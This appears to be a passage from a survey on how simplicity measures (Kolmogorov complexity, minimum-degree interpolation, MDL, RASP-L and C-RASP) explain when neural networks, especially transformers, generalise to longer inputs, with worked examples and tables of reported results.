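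Nobody has found a neutral way to pick the machine. One could require that it be easy to imitate on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that one must then choose the reference machine. Bauwens and colleagues show that a stricter definition of universality leaves exactly the same set of complexity functions to choose from. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* takes the more relaxed view that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. This may well be true, but it relies on our judgement of what is reasonable.

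### A rule that no program can carry out

Another drawback of measuring simplicity by program length over all programs is that no algorithm can always find the shortest program that fits. Suppose a program $M$ could always find it. There are $L = 2^{N+1}-1$ binary strings of length at most $N$, and so $2^L$ possible tables of labels for them. Only $2^L - 1$ programs are shorter than $L$ bits, so at least one table has no program shorter than $L$ bits.

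We could write a program that goes through the tables in order, uses $M$ to find the first one of this kind, and labels strings by looking them up in it. This program would contain only $M$, the number $N$ and a few instructions, so its length would be a constant plus about $\log_2 N$ bits. For large $N$, this is far less than $L$. The program would reproduce a table that no program shorter than $L$ can reproduce, which is a contradiction.

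Trying programs one at a time, shortest first, fails because some never halt. The learner can instead run all programs side by side and keep the shortest one found so far that fits the data. This eventually finds the shortest program that fits, but the learner can never be sure that it has.

Bauwens and colleagues note that no program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity even to within a constant, so choosing a better machine does not help. Restricting the language can make a sequence's complexity computable. *LT^2C^2* (2013) proposes one such language, and automata and grammars avoid the problem in the same way.

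Neth sees a dilemma in this. With enough data, the predictions of different universal machines converge, which makes the choice of machine seem less arbitrary. But no computer can carry out the full method, and computable approximations to it do not always converge. Gold's theorem avoids the dilemma for a class with an encoding system, because every admissible measure eventually leads to the target. But the user has to decide in advance which languages are possible.

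### Functions of lowest degree

Polynomials give another explicit measure of simplicity. Consider functions of $d$ inputs, each either $1$ or $-1$. Every such function is a unique sum of products of distinct inputs, each with a coefficient, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. For example, if three people vote and $x_i$ is 1 for yes and $-1$ for no, the majority is

$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3),$$

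which has degree 3.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues study the minimum-degree interpolator in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023). Among all functions that fit the training data, it is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree. Ties are broken by the same sum at the next degree down, and so on, which always leaves exactly one function.

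Take the target $x_0x_1$, and suppose the training data never contain $(-1,-1)$. The expression $(1-x_0)(1-x_1)$ is 0 on all the training inputs, so we can add any multiple of it without changing the fit:

$$x_0x_1 + \Delta(1-x_0)(1-x_1) = \Delta - \Delta x_0 - \Delta x_1 + (1+\Delta)x_0x_1.$$

Setting $\Delta = -1$ removes the product and leaves $x_0 + x_1 - 1$.

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | In the training data? | Target $x_0x_1$ | Minimum-degree interpolator |
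|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 |

The interpolator is right on all the training inputs, but on the missing input it gives a value that the target never takes. With three voters, if voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$. It wrongly gives a yes when voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes.

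Parity is the most complex kind of function under this measure. If we write $-1$ for the symbol 1 and $1$ for the symbol 0, parity is the product of all the inputs, which has the highest possible degree. Abbe and colleagues model short training strings by training only on inputs with at most $r$ entries of $-1$. They prove that some function of degree at most $r$ always fits these inputs, and that for a parity of $k$ inputs the interpolator's squared error exceeds $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. With $k=10$ and $r=5$, this is 15,876, although the correct outputs are all $1$ or $-1$.

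For some models, gradient descent leads to this interpolator without any explicit preference for low degree. Abbe and colleagues prove this for certain linear networks with linear targets, and for random-features models (networks with a fixed, random first layer and a trainable last layer) when the target depends on only a few of many inputs. The random-features result depends on the activation function, the non-linear step applied to each feature. If this function is $z^2$, products of two inputs are as easy to learn as single inputs, so the model no longer favours degree 1 over degree 2.

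### Inputs with new dimensions

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats longer inputs as inputs with more dimensions. In training, the first $N_0$ coordinates vary and the rest are always 1. At test time, more coordinates vary.

According to a "no free lunch" theorem for this setting, no learner does better than any other on average over all targets that fit the training data. These targets include every possible labelling of the unseen inputs, so each prediction is right for equally many of them. For example, there are 256 ways to label the eight binary strings of length 3. Averaged over all 256, a learner trained on strings up to length 2 gets four labels right, whether it returns parity or "exactly one 1". The theorem as printed allows any loss function, but the argument requires one that treats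 all labels alike, such as the number of mistakes.

A learner can therefore succeed on new dimensions only if it has a bias that suits the target, and this bias can come from the architecture. For example, if the target is $4x_1 + 3x_2$ and $x_2$ is always 1 in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is $4x_1 + 3$, which ignores $x_2$. But if the model receives only $u = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, the simplest function of $u$ that fits is $5u$, which equals the target everywhere. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' own version of this example, the model also receives $0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2$. By their definition, $4x_1 + 3$ is then again the minimum-degree interpolator, because its squared coefficients at degree 1 sum to 16, compared with 25 for $5u$.

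They find a similar difference between two ways of representing positions in a transformer, using a simplified attention model whose attention weights depend only on positions. With absolute positions, each pair of positions has its own weight. Short training inputs provide no information about pairs of later positions, and the interpolator that gradient descent approaches sets those weights to 0. With relative positions, all pairs the same distance apart share one weight. If the target is "copy the symbol just before the last one", the model can learn the weight for distance 1 from short inputs and use it at any length. The model generalises exactly when the target uses only distances that occur in training.

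The theorem assumes no long examples, but Chen, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tiny fraction of long sequences greatly improved length generalisation. Their explanation is that a model trained only on three-digit addition can ignore all later digits, but a few five-digit examples rule out this overly simple solution.

### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues for choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, rather than minimising description length. The weakest hypothesis is the one that permits the most possibilities. Bennett's principle is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

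Bennett illustrates the difference with a small world with only six possible complete statements, each a set of letters: *abcdjkz*, *ebgdjkz*, *ebcdk*, *afcdj*, *afchjk* and *efghjk*. The learner knows that the correct completion of *ab* is *abcdjkz* and that of *eb* is *ebgdjkz*. Both "contains *z*" and "contains *j* and *k*" fit these examples. The *z* hypothesis is shorter but permits only two of the six statements, while the weaker *j* and *k* hypothesis permits four. If the next input is *af*, the *z* hypothesis permits no completion, but the weaker one gives *afchjk*.

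The general argument assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett calculates that a hypothesis permitting $k$ of the $m$ possible outputs outside the known task has a probability of $2^k/2^m$ of generalising, which is highest for the weakest hypothesis. Bennett acknowledges that another principle may do better on particular tasks.

In an experiment, Bennett compared the two principles on binary addition and multiplication. Each task consisted of 16 correct strings, with four bits of input and four of output. The learner saw some of these strings and had to recover all 16 when one bit position was missing. The table gives the share of trials in which it recovered them all:

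| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest. Later papers, including *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), describe this as an improvement of 110–500%, but the correct range is 10–400%. The top figure compares success rates of 5% and 1%, where the margins of error are large. The gap at 14 examples is more convincing, although it comes from only two operations and one way of writing hypotheses.

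This advantage does not carry over to labelling strings. A language gives every string exactly one label, so, unlike the *z* hypothesis, it never runs out of permitted answers. If we count the permitted pairs of string and label up to any given length, all languages are equally weak, so we cannot use the principle to choose between them.

We could instead count accepted strings and choose the weakest language that fits the data, meaning the one that accepts the most strings. That language accepts every string longer than the cut-off. If the target is parity, it is wrong for half the strings of every greater length, no matter how much data the learner has. The number of rejected strings also fails the requirement that a complexity measure have only finitely many descriptions at each level, since infinitely many languages reject exactly one string.

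The optimality theorem shows that no principle can guarantee success at a cut-off below the length complexity. Bennett's result is consistent with this because it concerns the average over equally likely tasks, while the theorem concerns the worst case.

Bennett's criticism of simplicity is stronger where it concerns the choice of language. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) shows that if the vocabulary has a word for every possible set of states, every hypothesis can be described in one word, so all are equally simple. This is the extreme case of the relabelling argument. Bennett suggests that simplicity seems to work in practice because useful vocabularies give weak hypotheses short descriptions.

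### What simplicity assumes about targets

The case for simplicity rests on the assumption that real targets are much simpler than random ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, defend it against the "no free lunch" theorems. Those theorems give equal weight to every possible labelling, and nearly all labellings are patternless. At most about two in a million strings of bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Average performance over all labellings is therefore a poor guide to performance on the problems people want to solve.

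To show that real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues use trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular data sets. The compressed version contains the network and enough bits to correct its predictions. For most of the data sets, it is much smaller than a plain list of the labels. The choice of programming language can hardly affect this result, because it changes the length by a constant of a few hundred bits, while a plain list of labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits.

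*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) defends simplicity for language learning too, with the argument already given for MDL and positive examples.

However, the rule needs a target that is simpler than every rival that fits the data. Compressing a data set cannot test this, because the target and these rivals all give the same training labels. A constant of a few hundred bits is also far larger than the difference in description length between a two-state and a three-state automaton. For targets this small, a user has to justify the choice of measure, for instance by knowing that the process that produced the labels has few states or works by counting.

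## Does it work when networks are trained to be simple?

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its error, regardless of how many bits the weights take to write down. Several researchers have instead applied two-part MDL to neural networks, so that the learner minimises the bits needed to describe the network plus the bits needed to encode the data using it. Most of these networks learn from positive examples alone, and they predict the next symbol of a string instead of labelling whole strings.

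### A network in bits

The method requires an encoding for networks. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, use one for recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry values over from each step to the next. A unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies an activation function to the sum. The code for a network gives the number of units and then, for each unit:

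- its activation function, which costs from 0 bits for leaving the sum unchanged to 8 bits for a step function;
- its outgoing connections, each with a target unit, a weight, and one bit for whether it acts immediately or at the next step;
- its constant, if it has one.

Each weight is a fraction, encoded as one bit for the sign, then the numerator, then the denominator. To mark where each whole number ends, the code starts with one 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 1110101, and the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits.

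The usual way to keep a network simple is to penalise large weights. L1 regularisation adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. These penalties can rank weights in the opposite order to description length:

| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 1117/50,000 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 57 |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |

L2 penalises a weight of 1/10 twenty times as heavily as a weight of 1117/50,000, though 1/10 is much shorter to write. A single weight between 0 and 1 could have enough digits to store an entire training set, and neither L1 nor L2 would penalise the extra digits.

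Like every encoding, this one involves choices. Lan and colleagues set the encoding length of each activation function by hand, to match an intuitive idea of which functions are simple. The format also gives counters a short encoding, because a single unit that feeds its value back to itself with weight 1 is a counter.

### Evolving small networks

A tiny change to a weight can make its code much longer or shorter, so the objective has no useful gradient. Lan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 125,000 networks and repeatedly compares two of them. A mutated copy of the network with the shorter total description replaces the other. Mutations can change weights and add or remove units and connections. One run of 25,000 generations scores about three billion networks.

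One target was $a^nb^n$, the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training set had 500 strings, mostly short, with $n$ at most 22. The search found a network with one hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. On the string aabb, it behaves as follows:

| Symbol read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for "end" | Prediction |
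|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a (70%) or b (30%) |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a (70%) or b (30%) |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

Setting negative outputs to 0 and scaling the rest to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. The output for "end" is constant, and it is negligible whenever another output is positive. When the counter returns to 0 after the last b, the output for "end" is the only positive one, so scaling turns it into a probability of 1. The same rows apply to any $n$, which proves that the network is correct for strings of every length, with an error below one in a million in each probability.

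Lan and colleagues give similar proofs for $a^nb^nc^n$, $a^nb^{2n}$, $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$, balanced brackets and binary addition. Some of these proofs show only that the network is right about which symbols can come next, because the probabilities it gives them are slightly off. The network for $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$ uses a single counter, since it only needs the total number of a's and b's.

For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks by gradient descent in 84 configurations, with and without L1 and L2. The table gives test accuracy with the larger training sets:

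| Task | Evolved with MDL | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 100% | 99.8% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 100% | 99.8% |
| $a^nb^nc^nd^n$ | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| $a^nb^{2n}$ | 100% | 99.9% |
| $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$ | 100% | 98.9% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 10.8% |
| Binary addition | 100% | 79.4% |

Some of the differences look trivial because the measure understates a large gap. For $a^nb^n$, it counts only symbols that one can predict with certainty, such as every b after the first. The test strings had $n$ from 23 to 1,023. A network that never stopped predicting b would miss only the end of each string, about one counted symbol in 500, and would score 99.8%. The best standard network may therefore have got every test string wrong.

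The evolved networks were less accurate with only 100 training strings, reaching 96.5% on $a^nb^nc^n$ and 68.6% on $a^nb^nc^nd^n$. For $a^nb^nc^n$, the correct network found with 500 strings would also have had a shorter total description on the smaller set, so the error came from the search and not the objective. The accuracies for both methods are also somewhat inflated, because Lan and colleagues picked the best network for each task by its test performance. When they picked by training score instead, accuracy with the larger sets fell in only one case, to 97.6% on $a^nb^nc^n$.

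The evolved networks differ from the standard ones in their wiring and in how they were found, as well as in the objective. To separate these factors, Lan and colleagues ran the same genetic search on $a^nb^n$ with five objectives:

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Bits per training symbol | Bits per test symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | infinite |
| Fit and L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
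| Fit and L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | infinite |
| Fit and description length | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |
| Description length alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

The lowest achievable test cost is 0.258. An infinite cost means the network gave probability 0 to a symbol that then occurred. The MDL network fits the training data slightly worse than the three networks above it in the table, because those three matched accidental frequencies in the sample. The results are good evidence that the objective matters, though only for one language.

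### Where the search fails

With two kinds of brackets, a counter is no longer enough. A closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, so the network needs a stack. Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand, with 23 units. It stores the stack as one number in base 3, using the digit 2 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. After a round bracket and then a square one, the number is $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves remainder 1, so the next closing bracket must be square.

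They doubled the population to 250,000 and gave the search 20,000 training strings, but it never found this network or an equally good one. The best network it found had a total description length of 148,497 bits, compared with 147,804 for the hand-built one. MDL ranked the two correctly, so the failure was in the search. Lan and colleagues suggest that a partial stack may be no better than none, in which case small mutations that each improve the score may not lead to a complete one.

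The search scored billions of candidates to find networks with one or two hidden units, and it failed on a language that a short grammar describes. Its successes are therefore limited evidence about larger problems.

### Which objectives prefer the right network?

One can test an objective without solving the search problem, by building a correct network and checking how it scores. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) does this for $a^nb^n$ with an LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its memory it keeps at each step.

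An LSTM can count exactly only if the relevant gates are fully open. A gate approaches 1 only when its input is large. An input of 5 gives 0.993, and a counter at 100 would then lose about 0.67 in one step. The hand-built network therefore uses weights of 127, which L2 penalises severely. In the bit encoding, 127 takes few bits, and it takes two fewer than 128 because it has one fewer binary digit.

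Lan and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent. They tried 3,360 configurations, varying the training set, L1 and L2 regularisation, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping (ending training when the error on held-out strings stops falling). The best network was trained on strings with $n$ up to 21 and made correct predictions up to $n = 72$. At $n = 73$ it began to predict the end of the string one b too early.

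They then compared the lowest scores in the neighbourhood of each network. Lower is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Objective | Near the correct network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Fit and L1 (weight 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Fit and L2 (weight 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL, in bits | 3,920 | 5,880 |

L1 and L2 strongly favour the wrong network, and MDL favours the correct one. Fit alone can't distinguish between these two, but it gives a better score (0.357) to another trained network whose test accuracy was only 65%. Early stopping and dropout can stop training from reaching the network with the best score, but they don't change which network that is.

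The evidence is weaker for the paper's stronger claim, that the correct network is an optimum of the MDL objective and not of the others. Lan and colleagues varied the weights over a grid along two random directions, in a space of about a hundred dimensions, and found that the correct network had the lowest MDL score on the grid. But a random step turns round numbers into long fractions, so almost any network with round weights would probably look like an optimum in this test. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration is not exhaustive, and that some other network could have a better MDL score but perform worse.

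In 2025, Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages. They started from networks that were already correct and trained them further under different regularisers. The standard regularisers moved the networks away from the correct solutions, while MDL kept them close.

This supports the choice of objective, including for the bracket language on which the earlier search had failed. But starting from a known solution removes the need to find one, and a user who doesn't know the target can't do that. The targets are also very simple and the networks tiny, so these results don't show that the same encoding would favour the right solution to a problem that needs millions of weights.

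### Description length for transformers

A more practical approach is to make the description length smooth enough for gradient descent. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers by replacing each weight with a bell-shaped distribution. A wide distribution takes few bits to encode because the weight's exact value matters little.

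The number of bits needed to describe a weight also depends on a second distribution, which a group of weights shares. Training adjusts this distribution at the same time. It is a mixture of several bell curves. If the weights gather around a few values, the mixture can have a narrow peak at each, and describing a weight only requires naming its peak. For example, if half the weights are $-1$ and half are $1$, each takes one bit. With a single broad peak around 0, specifying the same weights reliably would take many more bits.

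Shaw and colleagues prove that, as the transformers get larger, the minimum of such an objective comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve. In their proof, extra symbols placed before the input store a program, and the rest of the transformer runs it. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the constant may be far larger than the differences between small targets.

They tested the objective on parity, with 100,000 labelled strings of length 1 to 20 for training and strings of length 21 to 40 for testing. One network started from weights that a compiler had produced from a short program, and the others started from random weights:

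| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit alone | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| From the program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The simple solution scores far better on the objective, as it should, but gradient descent from a random start does not get close to it. A list of the 100,000 training labels would take 100,000 bits, and the network it found is 28 times longer. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent did not help. It gave 2.4 million bits, fitted the training data badly and scored 49.6% on longer strings.

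The program processes one symbol per layer, and the network has 42 layers. This lets the network compute parity, which no C-RASP program recognises, but also prevents it from handling strings much longer than 40 symbols. Its perfect score therefore does not show length generalisation in the exact sense.

To find out why training failed, Shaw and colleagues tested a two-layer network on a much smaller problem, copying four bits. A hand-made solution needed 99 bits in total. The best result from a random start also copied every input correctly, but it needed 337 bits. The shared distribution had several narrow peaks in the hand-made solution, but in the trained network it had collapsed into a single peak. Random starting weights are spread out, so one broad peak probably describes them best at first, and once the other peaks have gone, nothing draws the weights together. Shaw and colleagues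 suggest that this collapse is one potential cause of the failure and propose looking for training methods that discourage it.

### When small weights are simple

Weights can hide information in their digits only if they have enough digits. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly until they halt, and allows only weights that are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$, up to a fixed maximum. For these networks, Musat proves that the smallest weights that can compute a function $f$ satisfy

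$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. With $p = 1$ or $p = 2$, the left-hand side is the L1 or L2 penalty, measured in units of the smallest possible weight.

The proof relies on counting non-zero weights. Each adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a small penalty means few non-zero weights. Describing a network with $k$ non-zero weights mainly requires specifying their positions, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits per weight. Conversely, one can store a program in these positions at nearly the same rate. A program of $K$ bits therefore needs about $K / \log_2 K$ non-zero weights, or roughly 50,000 for a million bits.

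This is consistent with the LSTM results. The transformers in the theorem have no gates that need large weights to stay open, and they attend only to the positions with the highest score, so they can compute exactly with small weights. The theorem is also about the limit of very complex functions, so it can't be used to tell which of two small networks for $a^nb^n$ has the lower penalty.

Musat's theorem describes the best network but does not establish whether gradient descent can find it. The theorem also does not extend to networks drawn at random, which Henry and colleagues used as a model of training. Musat shows that as looped transformers with independently drawn weights get larger, either the chance of a small penalty shrinks to zero or almost none of the networks ever produce any output.

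## Do transformers trained by gradient descent behave like the rule?

Ordinary training doesn't compare the complexity of different networks, and many functions fit the training strings but fail on longer ones. For example, the counting program "more 1s than 0s, and at most 50 symbols" agrees with majority on every string up to length 50 and rejects everything longer. Transformers trained on majority at these lengths can label much longer strings correctly, so training must favour some of the functions that fit over others. It may favour simple ones, but we would still need to know which measure of simplicity applies.

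### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program can apply a function to each symbol, or combine information from several positions as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restricted RASP to operations they expected a transformer to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. Its programs use only small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they cannot do other calculations with positions, such as finding the middle of a string.

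Zhou and colleagues propose as a "toy model" that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. This is the minimum-complexity interpolator with program length as the measure. Their main conjecture is more cautious. It concerns transformers that have learned their training distribution almost perfectly, and says that such a transformer is likely to length-generalise if:

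- a single transformer can perform the task at every length;
- the task has a simple RASP-L program;
- no shorter program fits the training data but fails elsewhere.

The last condition is the familiar requirement that the data contain a distinguishing string for every simpler rival.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on seven tasks:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Trained up to length | Result on longer inputs |
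|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | 50 | near perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent of 52 symbols | yes | 10 | median 50% correct at 60 |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | yes | 40 | perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | yes | 35 | strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of two symbols | no | varied | fails at 50 |
| Add decimal numbers | no | varied | chance level at 5 or more symbols beyond training |
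| Parity | no | varied | chance level at 5 or more symbols beyond training |

The range of lengths in the training data also mattered. Models learned to count at greater lengths only if their training sequences ranged from short to long, and they did not generalise at all when the sequences were all the same length.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the tasks to give them shorter programs. For parity, they had the model write down the running answer after each 1, with labels marking the positions of the input symbols. Each step then needs only the previous answer and the next 1, so no loop is necessary. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 symbols were perfect at length 50, as were all models trained on strings of up to 40. But when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, they chose intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a longer program, and accuracy fell.

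The conjecture is difficult to refute. Finding the shortest RASP-L program for a data set is probably infeasible, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so one can always attribute a failure to a shorter program that nobody has found. They also designed RASP-L to contain what transformers learn easily, so some of the agreement with experiments comes from the design. A stronger test needs a formal language in which one can prove that no program performs a given task.

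### An idealised form of training

Huang and colleagues provided this in 2024 with C-RASP, the language of prefix counts, extended with limited information about positions. They also replaced gradient descent with a procedure simple enough to analyse. For each length $n$, the procedure considers transformers that accept inputs of up to $n$ symbols. It keeps those that match the target $f$ on every input of length at most $n/2$, and chooses one, $T_n$, whose penalty $\mathcal{R}$ is almost as small as possible:

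$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_{T \text{ fits}} \mathcal{R}(T).$$

The $1/n$ is there because the smallest penalty may not be attained by any one transformer. Apart from this slack, the procedure is the minimum-complexity interpolator, with $\mathcal{R}$ as the complexity measure. The penalty adds up:

- the number of layers and of attention heads per layer;
- the number of bits of precision;
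- the size of the weights, and the rank of the matrices that determine what information attention passes on;
- the squares of the attention scores that depend on position alone.

Two positions more than $n/2$ apart never occur together in a training string, so the data cannot show how much one should attend to the other. The position term therefore penalises such attention unless the training strings require it. Ordinary training does not include this term, but Huang and colleagues find that standard random starting weights tend to keep its value bounded when the network is wide.

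The penalty doesn't depend on the network's width, so infinitely many transformers can have a penalty below a given level. Huang and colleagues prove that these transformers together carry out only finitely many different algorithms, even though their number seems to break the condition that only finitely many descriptions lie at each level of complexity.

The rest of the proof resembles Gold's. If one fixed algorithm of the right kind computes the target at every length, the penalty never has to exceed a certain value, so the procedure chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm eventually fails on some training string, so beyond some length $N_0$, every $T_n$ is right on all inputs up to length $n$, twice the length of its training strings. Any target computed by a C-RASP program meets the fixed-algorithm condition, even if the program also uses periodic position information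 and looks a fixed distance back.

The theorem gives no value for $N_0$, and no computable formula can bound it for C-RASP as a whole. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a later extension of the guarantee to alphabets of unlimited size.

If no such algorithm computes the target, the penalty must grow without limit as the training strings get longer. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ bits is one such target. Huang and colleagues prove that when one of their fixed algorithms reads $2N$ symbols, what it computes in the second half can depend on only about $\log N$ bits of information from the first half, whereas copying needs all $N$ bits. Addition is at least as hard, since adding zero to a number copies it.

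### Experiments on expressibility

Huang and colleagues trained transformers by gradient descent on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 51–100 and 101–150. They used 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark and eight other tasks, including majority, sorting, copying, addition and parity. For the regular languages, the network had to predict which symbols could come next, and they counted a test string as correct only if every prediction was right.

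Thirteen of the 17 languages have a program in C-RASP with position information, and Huang and colleagues proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four. They also generalised on the five other tasks with programs, but failed on parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols.

Older classifications of difficulty do worse. A star-free language is one that a regular expression can describe without the repetition operator, if it may use "not" instead. Dot-depth measures how complicated such an expression must be. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. If we predict success for every task inside a class and failure for every task outside it, the numbers of correct predictions are:

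| Class | Regular languages (17) | Other tasks (8) |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP with position information | 17 | 8 |
| Star-free languages | 13 | does not apply |
| AC⁰ | 15 | 3 |

No threshold on dot-depth would separate the successes from the failures. Transformers generalised on brackets nested up to twelve deep, which have dot-depth 12, but failed on a language of dot-depth 2, the strings over 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. An automaton needs only two states to recognise this language, because it only has to remember whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0.

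Huang and colleagues chose each network's size and learning rate by its accuracy on lengths 51–100, so only lengths 101–150 are a fair test. For all but the largest networks, they averaged five runs that had fitted the training lengths perfectly. The successes therefore show that transformers can generalise to longer inputs under good conditions, but not how often they do. The failures are more convincing because they happened even with settings chosen to help the networks.

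*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses these results to predict whether transformers will succeed on a task. It predicts success if the task has a program in C-RASP with position information, and failure if solving the task would also solve parity or the problem of remembering the last relevant symbol.

### A narrower prediction and a larger test

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, predicted success on fewer languages. They studied transformers that round every number to a fixed precision and have no position information, and proved that these recognise exactly the languages of automata that never return to a state they have left. This class excludes even brackets nested one deep, because the automaton must keep returning to its start state.

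They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500, using five random seeds (different starting weights) and three learning rates. For comparison, they trained LSTMs on the same tasks. The networks had to accept or reject whole strings:

| Language | In the predicted class? | Best transformer | Mean over transformer runs | Best LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
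| Parity | no | 52.1% | 50.6% | 100% |
| Brackets up to two deep | no | 83.4% | 64.2% | 100% |
| Brackets one deep | no | 87.7% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Five simpler languages | yes | 100% on each | 88.8% to 100% | 100% on each |

The transformers failed on all seven languages outside the class, including four not in the table. Rounding does not explain the failures, because the networks used 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough to spread attention evenly over 500 positions.

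The results on brackets appear to contradict those of Huang and colleagues, whose transformers generalised on brackets nested two, three, four and twelve deep. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* addresses the conflict with a larger test. It gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, so researchers no longer have to find a program, or prove that none exists, by hand for each language.

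Two of its example languages look almost alike. One consists of strings made from the blocks $ab$ and $bbaa$, and the other of strings made from $ab$ and $aabb$. Transformers generalise on the $bbaa$ language but not on the $aabb$ language. The explanation uses the balance, which is the number of $a$'s minus the number of $b$'s so far. Within a block $bbaa$, the balance goes to −1, −2, −1 and 0. At −1, the program must determine whether a $b$ or an $a$ comes next. It can do this by comparing how often the balance has gone from −1 to −2 with how often it has gone from −1 to 0. These counts are equal the first time the balance is −1 in a block and differ by one the second time.

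Within a block $aabb$, the balance goes to 1, 2, 1 and 0. The corresponding totals count the steps from 1 up to 2 and the steps from 1 down to 0. But each $ab$ block adds only to the second total, so the difference between the totals also depends on the number of $ab$ blocks so far, and the program can no longer use it to work out where it is in the current block. The smallest automata have six states for the $bbaa$ language and five for the $aabb$ language, so counting states ranks the two in the wrong order for transformers.

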